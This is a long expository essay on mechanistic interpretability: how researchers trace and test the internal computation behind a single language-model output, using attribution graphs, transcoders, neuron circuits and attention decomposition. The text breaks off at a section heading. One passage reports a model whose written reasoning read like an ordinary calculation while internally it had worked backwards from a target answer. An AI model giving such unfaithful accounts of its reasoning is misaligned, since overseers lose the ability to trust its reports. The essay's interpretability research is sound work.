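# Making mechanistic explanations of a single model output readable and checkable

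## What it takes to explain a single output, and why it is hard

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers train these models on large amounts of text and do not write their internal steps by hand, so researchers have to work out the steps afterwards. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

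Explaining a single output means describing how the model produced it. Given the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a capable model continues with "Austin". A person who did not know the answer by heart would work it out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A model might do the same, but it could also produce the same word from a direct association between Dallas and Austin that does not involve Texas, learned because the two cities often appear together in text.

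In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, as it completed almost exactly this prompt. They found both routes. In one, activity representing Dallas led to activity representing Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to favour "Austin". The other ran in parallel and linked Dallas directly to Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with California activity, the model answered "Sacramento". A mechanistic explanation of the output is an account of which parts of the model were active, what each represented, and what each did to the next.

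### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Explaining why the model produced "Austin" largely means explaining how it computed the logit for "Austin".

Between the input and the logits lies a stack of layers, in a design known as the transformer. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers that begins as a representation of the token itself. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Elhage and colleagues named it the residual stream, and its value after layer *i* is a running sum:

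rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here *a* is what the layer's attention part adds and *m* is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and in the Dallas prompt a head can copy something about "Dallas" to the final word "is", where the model has to produce the next token. The MLP works within a single position. Each of its neurons computes one number, called its activation, from the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that activation. The main model in *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) is small by current standards, with 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers, and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer.

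Most neurons respond to more than one thing. A single neuron might respond to Texas, chess openings and Korean verb endings (an invented but typical example), so a researcher learns very little from seeing it active. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

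One response is to train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in different units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and each often corresponds to a concept people can name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a set of 30 million features for Haiku. Features only approximate the model's activity, though. This set failed to reproduce about a fifth of the MLP activity, by the researchers' normalized error measure.

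It is also unclear whether features are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, matches verbs to subjects. Using a better method of scoring neurons, they built circuits as compact as those made of features. They also found small sets of neurons for the city-to-state step in prompts like the Dallas one. These results undercut the claim that explanations made of neurons are hopelessly large, though some neurons in these sets may still be hard to name.

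### Other things people call explanations

Some methods, such as *DeltaTrace* (2026), give each word of the prompt a score. *DeltaTrace* compares the log-probability of the answer with and without certain prompt tokens masked, and divides the difference among those tokens. Each token's share can be positive or negative, and the shares add up to the total difference. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" and "capital" would probably receive large shares whether the model used a two-step computation or a direct association. "Texas" cannot receive a score because it is not in the prompt.

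One could also ask the model how it reached its answer. It may well reply that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. But that reply comes from a separate computation, and it need not describe the one that produced the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku's written reasoning read like an ordinary calculation, while internally the model had started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead there.

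Most confusion comes from mixing up explaining one output with finding the circuit for a whole task, meaning the set of components a model uses for every prompt of some type. Much earlier work looked for task circuits by averaging over many examples. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested how well such an average describes individual examples. For each of six tasks, they extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that recur in at least half the examples. The median share was 89 or 78 percent, depending on the scoring method, when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but only about 4 percent when they were neurons.

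The high figures are less reassuring because the same heads and blocks kept appearing in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Disabling another task's circuit often hurt performance on a task about as much as disabling its own.

Even within a task, a circuit that explains the model's behaviour on some prompts can fail on slightly different ones. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on questions about the first entity in a prompt scored 0.93 for reproducing the model's behaviour on those questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for one task trigger different circuits, and concludes that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable.

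So an explanation of "Austin" covers only this prompt in this wording, and any broader claim needs its own evidence. Such evidence sometimes exists. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) examined 100 prompts of the Dallas type in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. The kind of step seems to carry over across prompts much better than the individual neurons do.

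### How much there is to read

In the feature set for Haiku, an average of 235 features are active at each token, compared with 88 for an 18-layer research model. A ten-token prompt in Haiku would therefore have about 2,350 active features, and about 2.8 million links if every pair could be linked. The real number is lower because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and never backwards through the text. Still, Ameisen and colleagues report that their attribution graphs, which map what each active component contributed to the next, can reach millions of links even for short prompts. After they remove the unimportant parts, hundreds of components and tens of thousands of links often remain.

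The Dallas prompt is about as simple as such prompts get, but its graph in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has 1,182 features above the chosen influence threshold. The public, hand-curated version has 22, in five named groups. Readers of the short version have to trust the person who cut the other 98 percent.

Explaining an output is also slow. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating one graph takes one to two researcher-hours. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer. At that pace, a thousand outputs would take one person six months to a year. These times apply when the method works, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

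### Legible, checkable, faithful

A good explanation must meet three separate demands. It is *legible* if a reader can follow it and restate it in a reasonable time. It is *checkable* if it makes predictions that a test on the model could disprove. It is *faithful* if it describes the mechanism the model actually used, not just a plausible one. Some invented explanations of "Austin" show how easily an explanation can meet some of these demands but not others.

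The explanation "The model drew on its knowledge of American geography" is easy to follow, but no experiment could contradict it. "One neuron in layer 10 stores the pair Dallas–Austin, and without it the model fails" is just as easy to follow, and a researcher can test it by switching the neuron off. If the model still answers "Austin", the explanation is wrong, but it is still better than the first one because the researcher can find that out.

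A printout of every multiplication the model performed would be faithful by construction. It would also be checkable, since one could use it to work out the result of any change to the model, but nobody could read it. At the other extreme is an explanation such as "Something to do with Texas, somewhere in the middle layers, helps." For Haiku, this is legible and, as far as anyone can tell, true, but it is so vague that no particular test would count against it and a reader could not distinguish it from a lucky guess.

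In practice the demands compete, because any cut that makes an explanation easier to read may remove something the model used. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. They evaluate their graphs for interpretability, sufficiency (how much of the behaviour the graph accounts for) and mechanistic faithfulness. But they deliberately do not measure the sufficiency of the simplified diagrams they publish, so the diagrams most readers will look at have been evaluated the least. These diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that only mark a prompt as arithmetic.

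### Contribution and cause

Every component adds to the residual stream, so if we hold a final rescaling step fixed, we can split the logit of "Austin" into a sum with one term per component. A neuron's term is its activation multiplied by how strongly its vector points towards "Austin". Picking out the largest terms is not enough to explain the output, because a component's term doesn't measure what would have happened without that component.

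Suppose the route through Texas adds 6 to the logit of "Austin", the direct route adds 4, and another component subtracts 3. The total is 7, and the runner-up, "Houston", has a logit of 0. If we remove the route through Texas and leave everything else unchanged, "Austin" drops to 1 and still wins, so removing the largest contributor doesn't change the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues describe parallel mechanisms like these as typical. *ADAG* (2026), which covers the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, contains a possible sign of one. After an intervention on the group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" was still the top answer at 52.7 percent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 percent. A second route would explain this, but so would Texas-related neurons missing from the group, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

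Contributions also cancel each other out. Across 18 models, Oskin found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net, so for a net push of 1, the supporting terms add up to 8 and the opposing terms to 7. The size of the explanation therefore depends heavily on how the terms are counted. Counting every term by its absolute size gives 3,000 to 200,000 components for a single prediction, while measuring against the net gives dozens. In Oskin's main model, 53 components account for 90 percent of a prediction, removing 13 changes the answer, and 8 are enough to produce it when everything else at that position is set to zero. Only the 13 and the 8 come from changing the model and observing the result.

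A direct term also doesn't capture what later layers do with a component's output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier one wrote, so the earlier head's score may be too small or have the wrong sign.

The obvious remedy is to remove a component and watch what happens, a procedure called ablation. Here researchers ran into a further problem, which they call self-repair: other components seem to compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, "backup" heads appeared to take over when the main ones were gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing takes over. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false, and varied the signal in one or two key neurons by degrees instead of deleting it. Call the strength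 of the signal λ, with 1 for normal, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed. The contribution of a later unit then followed a straight line,

E = own + γλ

for 68 of the 81 units they tested. In 52 of these the slope γ was negative. Take a unit with own = 1 and γ = −2. In normal operation it contributes −1, against the answer. Remove the signal and it contributes +1. Someone who only compares before and after would call it a backup, although its response to the signal was there all along.

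The evidence comes mainly from one task measured at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units because their vocabulary related to truth and falsity, so the share of such counterweights in a whole model could differ considerably. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead examines how causal responsibility reorganizes once a circuit is disrupted. Both accounts have much the same practical implication for the Dallas prompt. The change in output after removing the Texas features combines their own effect with the response of everything downstream, so a small change is weak evidence that they did not matter.

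These difficulties determine the order of the work. A researcher first decides exactly what to explain, for instance why "Austin" and not "Houston", and traces what contributed to it. The basic trace does not show why attention moved the information it did, or which features mattered by staying inactive, so the researcher has to study those separately. The researcher then cuts the graph to a readable size, labels the remaining components, and groups the ones that play the same role. The result is a hypothesis, which the researcher tests by changing the model's internal activity, before looking for false or rival explanations that would have passed the same tests. Methods that describe internal states directly in sentences can produce a hypothesis faster, but their descriptions also need testing. Finally, the researcher writes up the result in enough detail for a reader to check it.

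## Choosing the target and tracing what contributed to it

Tracing works backwards from a number, so to explain why a model answered "Austin", the researcher first has to choose which number to trace. It could be the logit of "Austin", the difference between that logit and another answer's, or the sum of the few highest logits. Each choice gives a different explanation of the same computation.

Suppose only two components matter (the numbers are invented). One represents the request for a capital and adds 3 to the logit of every capital city. The other represents Texas and adds 2 to the logits of "Austin" and "Texas".

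| Target | Capital component | Texas component |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" alone | 3 | 2 |
| "Austin" minus "Sacramento" | 0 | 2 |
| "Austin" minus "Texas" | 3 | 0 |
| "Austin" plus "Sacramento" plus "Texas" | 6 | 4 |

When the target is "Austin" minus "Sacramento", the capital component cancels out because it raised both answers equally. This is correct, since the component didn't affect the choice between those two. But a reader who saw only this explanation might conclude that the model ignored the word "capital".

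Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features for "sport" raised "basketball", "football" and other sports, while basketball features linked to Jordan raised "basketball" and lowered "football". Explaining "basketball" minus "football", instead of "basketball" alone, would therefore give "sport" a smaller role and Jordan a larger one.

A component that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, but an explanation of a single logit can still include it. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem but requires a rival answer, which is easy to choose when the task supplies one. In their subject-verb tests, for example, Arora and colleagues used the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For questions about state capitals, they summed the five highest logits and kept each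 neuron that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the total. *ADAG* uses the same settings. Summing the logits suits automatic tracing, but it explains why five tokens scored highly rather than why "Austin" beat the other four.

Measuring a component's contribution also requires a baseline, which can be zero or the component's activity on a second prompt, such as the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Using the second prompt removes everything that is equally active on both, including most of what the model does with the word "capital". Arora and colleagues tried both baselines and found compact neuron circuits with each.

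### When the output is long

A model that reasons before answering might write "Dallas is in Texas" and then "so the answer is Austin". Tracing "Austin" would lead back to "Texas", a word the model itself had just written. Many existing methods score only the prompt's direct influence on the text being explained, so they miss its influence through the earlier sentence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, add the missing links. Their method, CAGE, can use any existing way of scoring influence, such as deleting a sentence and measuring how far the probability of the later text falls. It scores each generated sentence against everything before it, sets negative scores to zero, and scales the rest to sum to 1. With these shares in a table A, the total influence along chains of every length is

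Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose the answer owes 0.8 to an intermediate sentence and 0.2 to the question, and the intermediate sentence owes 0.5 to each of two facts in the prompt. Each fact then receives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the credit. A method that counted only direct influence would give both facts nothing.

Walker and Ewetz checked the scores with deletion tests on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They blanked out prompt sentences one by one, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. A faster fall suggests that the model relied on the high-scoring sentences. CAGE beat the direct method in all 120 comparisons, by an average of 16 percent on arithmetic word problems and 11 percent on two other datasets. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

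CAGE's headline gain of 40 percent comes from a different test, in which the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and checked whether each relevant sentence received roughly its fair share of credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the fraction of relevant sentences that passed ranged only from 0.15 to 0.64.

The nodes of a CAGE graph are pieces of text, so the graph shows nothing about the model's internals. It also leaves out any sentence that counted against the answer. When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores and dropped the scaling, signs flipped along the chains and some totals grew extremely large. For a mechanistic explanation, CAGE is most useful as a first step, to find which generated sentence to examine more closely.

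### From direct contributions to a graph

Once there is a target, an early and cheap way to trace it is direct logit attribution, which splits the logit into one term per component. The term for component *c* is

contribution of *c* = (o_c · u) / s

Here o_c is what the component added to the residual stream at the last position, u is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of "Austin", and s is the final rescaling, held fixed. Replacing u with the difference between the vectors for "Austin" and "Houston" gives the component's contribution to the difference between their logits.

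Direct terms ignore what later layers do with a component's output, so a feature that detects "Dallas" gets no credit for activating a Texas feature. To measure how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. Influence summed over all paths predicted the changes best. Direct contributions came second, ahead of how active each feature was.

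Including the intermediate steps means splitting up each feature's activation in the same way as the logit. This is difficult because MLPs are nonlinear. If a neuron switches on only when two inputs are both present, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rewrite the model, for one prompt only, into a form in which the division is exact, which they call the local replacement model.

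The researchers begin by replacing the MLPs with transcoder features. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP. Each of its features becomes active when the match between its encoder vector and the residual stream exceeds a threshold. The feature then adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once. With the largest set of features for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in only about half of the test cases. Those cases were fairly hard, since the researchers left out tokens the original model predicted with 80 percent confidence or more.

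Next they run the original model on the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, and the numbers the model divides by when it normalises the residual stream, at their values from that run. Attention then moves fixed proportions of information between positions, and normalising divides by a constant. The drawback is that the trace shows what attention moved but not why.

Finally, they add a fixed correction at each layer and position for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The rewritten model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. Because the correction forces this match, it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, and their activations and logits can differ as soon as someone changes an activation.

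### Edges, and why they add up

The attribution graph is a map of this rewritten model. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections (called error nodes) and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between them. To get the weight, one follows the source's decoder vector along every linear route to the target, either staying in the residual stream or passing through frozen attention heads, and measures how well what arrives matches the target's encoder vector.

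The residual stream is a sum, and after the freezing every route is linear. A feature's match with the stream, called its pre-activation, is therefore the sum of its incoming edges:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t)

In an invented example, a Texas feature has a threshold of 1. A Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes +1.5. A "state" feature contributes 2 × 0.4 = +0.8, and an error node contributes −0.3. The sum is 2.0, which is above the threshold, so the Texas feature is active at 2.0 and passes that value along its outgoing edges.

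If we remove the Dallas feature, the sum falls to 0.5 and the Texas feature switches off. Its activation drops by 2.0, although the edge from Dallas was only 1.5. The edges account exactly for the original activation, but because of the threshold, they don't always equal the effect of removing an input.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one case, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

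### The acronym case

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The group does not exist, so the model could not have memorised its acronym.

The graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that favour its initial in the right place, for example an "A" as the second of the three letters. These lead to features for "say DAG", which raise the logit. Features for "say DA_", where the underscore stands for any letter, form an intermediate group. The groups also have direct edges to the logit, through attention alone. Other features represent being inside an acronym and the acronym starting with "N".

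"National" has almost no influence in the graph, even though the model has to avoid repeating its initial, which is already in the prompt. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the graph leaves out.

They then checked the paths by reversing the sign of whole groups of features in the real model. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" affected "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output until they made the change five times as strong, which shows that a weak test can make a real step in a computation look unimportant. The "say _A" group has one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and affects the output only through "say DA_".

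### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

This graph used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. The simpler alternative is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. Models often write the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early shrinks relative to the rest of the stream unless later layers write it again. With per-layer transcoders, each repeat appears as another node, while a single cross-layer feature can represent all of them.

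Average path length measures how much cross-layer features shorten an explanation. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues scale the edges into each node so that their absolute values sum to 1, multiply these values along each path to get its strength, and weight the average by path strength. On a prompt requiring an analogy between capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Error nodes also generally accounted for less of the output in the cross-layer graphs.

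But the shorter, cross-layer graph can leave out part of the model's computation. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, all of which the cross-layer graph puts in layer 1. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthen each other through the layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model arrived at "Denmark".

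I would therefore not treat a short path as evidence that the model used few steps. Per-layer graphs have a different weakness, because the trace can break off where a feature in a long chain of repetitions is missing from the dictionary.

### Tracing through neurons

Tracing through neurons doesn't require a second network, but it must handle the nonlinearities that transcoders bypass. Arora and colleagues do this with RelP, a form of relevance propagation. The model runs forward normally. In the backward pass from the target, RelP treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by the constant it amounted to on this prompt. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient, which is the rate at which the target would change with that activation if those constants stayed fixed.

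Neurons in recent models multiply two numbers, so assigning credit requires one more rule. For example, if a neuron computes 2 × 3 = 6, the gradient for the first number is 3, so that number receives a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The second number likewise receives 6, making the total 12, twice the product. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication, so each number receives 3 and the credit adds up to 6.

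RelP needs one backward pass through the model. Integrated gradients, the usual method, averages the gradient over several steps between a baseline and the actual activation, and took ten passes in the same experiments. The compact subject-verb circuits used RelP for scoring, but the choice of activations also affected circuit size. Circuits built from activations inside the MLP were about a hundred times smaller than those built from the numbers in its output.

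For the Dallas question, the trace in Llama 3.1 8B returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 of them by hand. These fell into six groups much like those in Haiku: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Some neurons' labels don't clearly match their group. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and the automatic description of one in the "say Austin" group is "words ending in 'un'".

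### The dispute over neurons and learned features

Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons and found that neurons did worse on every measure, including two interpretability scores that rely on a language model. Arora and colleagues object that this was a weak version of the neuron approach, because it selected neurons by how active they were rather than by how much they contributed to the output.

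The two sides now seem to be partly studying the same things. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the models they imitate. Many features were near copies of a single neuron, with closely matching encoder and decoder vectors. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activity.

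The other features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained each transcoder twice from different random starting points, most features did not recur. Of those that did, 78 percent were neuron copies in the smallest transcoder and 48 percent in the largest. About 22,000 of the largest transcoder's million features recurred, which is close to the 20,480 units in the model if each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately. An explanation that relies on a feature that does not recur may partly describe the transcoder rather than the model.

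*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B classified about 90 percent of neuron sides as having one main function and only 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs has often expanded from one kind of input to related ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing".

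Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers in a companion article, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They removed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. Describing a Colorado neuron as "something about American places" might be enough to pass. In a harder simulation test, activations predicted from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, at least where the neuron fired strongly.

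The case for learned features is strongest where neurons work poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, and found a matching transcoder feature for 75.6 percent of 1,500 phrases but a matching neuron for almost none. When they traced how Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", they found three neurons involved, each with several meanings, while the transcoder had a clean feature for red. Neuron copies of features are also much rarer in early layers. Neurons are easiest to interpret when strongly active, and at lower activations they were harder to interpret than features.

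Neurons have a clear advantage in faithfulness because a trace that includes all of them leaves nothing out, so it needs no error nodes. That advantage shrinks when the researcher keeps only the strongest neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model reduced this way matched the original's text predictions more closely than transcoders did, but only after they trained a small correction for it.

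I think the choice between neurons and learned features is still open, but the burden of proof has shifted towards features. For the late steps of the Dallas prompt, such as "say Austin", neurons are probably good enough, and anyone using learned features there ought to show what they add. For recognising names and phrases in the early layers, features still look better. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many parts for a person to interpret easily.

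### Splitting the weights instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up the model's weights, whereas the two approaches above divide up its activity. They split each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which detects one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Together with a small remainder, the pieces add up to the original matrix. They train the pieces with the aim that any given input needs only a few, and that removing any combination of the others, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible, leaves the output unchanged.

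Applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method used about 10,000 pieces in all and 205 at a typical token. A list of 205 pieces is no shorter than a list of transcoder features, but it also covers the attention layers, where a single piece usually spans several heads. Allowing more pieces did not increase the number used, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting features into narrower ones.

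The weight pieces reproduced the model better than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method was trained in its usual way, but not when all the methods had the same training objective. The removal guarantee is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of removals, the model's predictions were still somewhat close to the original, but after 160 steps they were far from it. Bushnaq and colleagues also dispute that attribution graphs describe the model's own computation, an objection that belongs with the rival explanations. Their method is promising, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a model large enough to answer the Dallas question reliably.

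### What it costs

Training is the most compute-intensive part of using learned features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and that the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training text, would take 3,844 hours. A cross-layer transcoder has many more parameters than a per-layer one with the same number of features, with roughly nine times as many decoder parameters in an 18-layer model. But it needs fewer features, and the researchers found that it performed as well or better with the same training compute.

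After that, each graph takes about one backward pass per node traced, so the ten-token Haiku prompt with 2,350 active features would take about 2,350 passes. To save time, one can start from the output and trace back only from the most influential nodes found so far. RelP needs no training and scores all the neurons in a single pass, but computing the links between them takes many more passes.

Researchers have already published transcoders for some open models, including Gemma-2-2B. The open-source library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from these transcoders, so anyone studying the Dallas prompt in such a model can run the trace without training their own.

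## Explaining attention and features that stayed inactive

An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Each edge also sums the effects of all the heads that carried information along it, so the graph doesn't show which heads were responsible. This hardly matters for some prompts, but for others the main step is where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

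### Two graphs that miss the main step

One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the logit. It shows only that the model output "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. But "visiting" also occurred earlier, and the graph doesn't show why the model copied the name instead.

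Researchers already had a better explanation for very small models. Models with only two attention layers and no MLPs contain induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Here the current word is "Aunt", so the heads attend to "Sally", which followed it last time. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their newer method could count as a step backwards in this case.

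The other failure involves a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer, which is the part that needs explaining.

The researchers manually found three features that seemed to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these features mattered. They guessed that the final token attends to wherever these features are active and picks up the letter stored there. They could not confirm this from the graph, nor could they rule out that the model instead tags each letter and its year with a shared label and uses the label to attend directly to the letter.

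### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Each head computes a query vector from the residual stream at the position where the model is about to produce a token, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The attention score for a position is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these set how much the head copies from each position.

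Queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream. If the stream is a sum of features, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, which *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes as

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature *i* at the query position, zⱼ is the activation of feature *j* at the key position, and sᵢⱼ measures how well the two features match in this head. In practice there are also terms for whatever the features don't reproduce.

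Suppose a query feature for "an aunt's name comes next" has an activation of 2, a key feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has an activation of 3, and their match is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. Removing either feature removes all 3, so the credit belongs to the pair, and crediting each feature separately would count the same 3 twice.

The drawback is the number of pairs. Haiku's transcoder has an average of 235 active features at each position, which gives 235² = 55,225 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Doubling the number of active features quadruples the number of pairs. Researchers therefore sort the pairs by size and read the largest.

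### Finding the heads and reworking the two prompts

A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, so *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each head contributed to each edge. These contributions are hard to measure when two features are several layers apart, because information can pass through chains of heads. If each layer has 12 heads and information can also bypass the layer, there are 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers.

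They therefore train a sparse autoencoder at every layer, a network that re-expresses the residual stream itself as sparse features, and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge can then pass through only one attention layer. The contribution of head *h*, which they call its head loading, is

loading(h) = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, O_h V_h is the transformation the head applies to what it copies, and attention_h is the weight it places on the source position. In exchange, the researchers give up linear edges through the MLPs, so those edges may be harder to interpret or hold only for this prompt. The alternatives they tried accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

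On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of attention heads carried "Sally" to the final "Aunt". Two kinds of feature pair raised these heads' attention scores, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. The model had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name in an earlier step, where "first name" features on "Sally" matched features for titles that precede names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the heads copied "Aunt" information to "Sally".

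To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from "Sally" only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

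Even this account is simplified. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", "Mary" features match "token after Mary" features, and aunt-or-uncle features match each other. The two matches interact little, so an explanation that gave only one would be incomplete.

For the World War II question, the heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with features for needing a multiple-choice answer on the query side. A constant term on the query side also raised the scores of correct answers, which suggests that these heads attend more to correct answers in any context. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer as expected from this mechanism. The explanation of how the model identified 1945 as correct is still incomplete. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end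 of the war and features for the question, but error nodes hide the connection between them.

A question about bananas shows most clearly why it helps to look at individual heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, much of the input comes from features on the word "banana", and the differences between those features don't explain the opposite answers. However, yellow and banana features together raise the attention scores of one set of heads and lower those of another, while red and banana features do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and added a red one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question.

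### Why a large score is not enough

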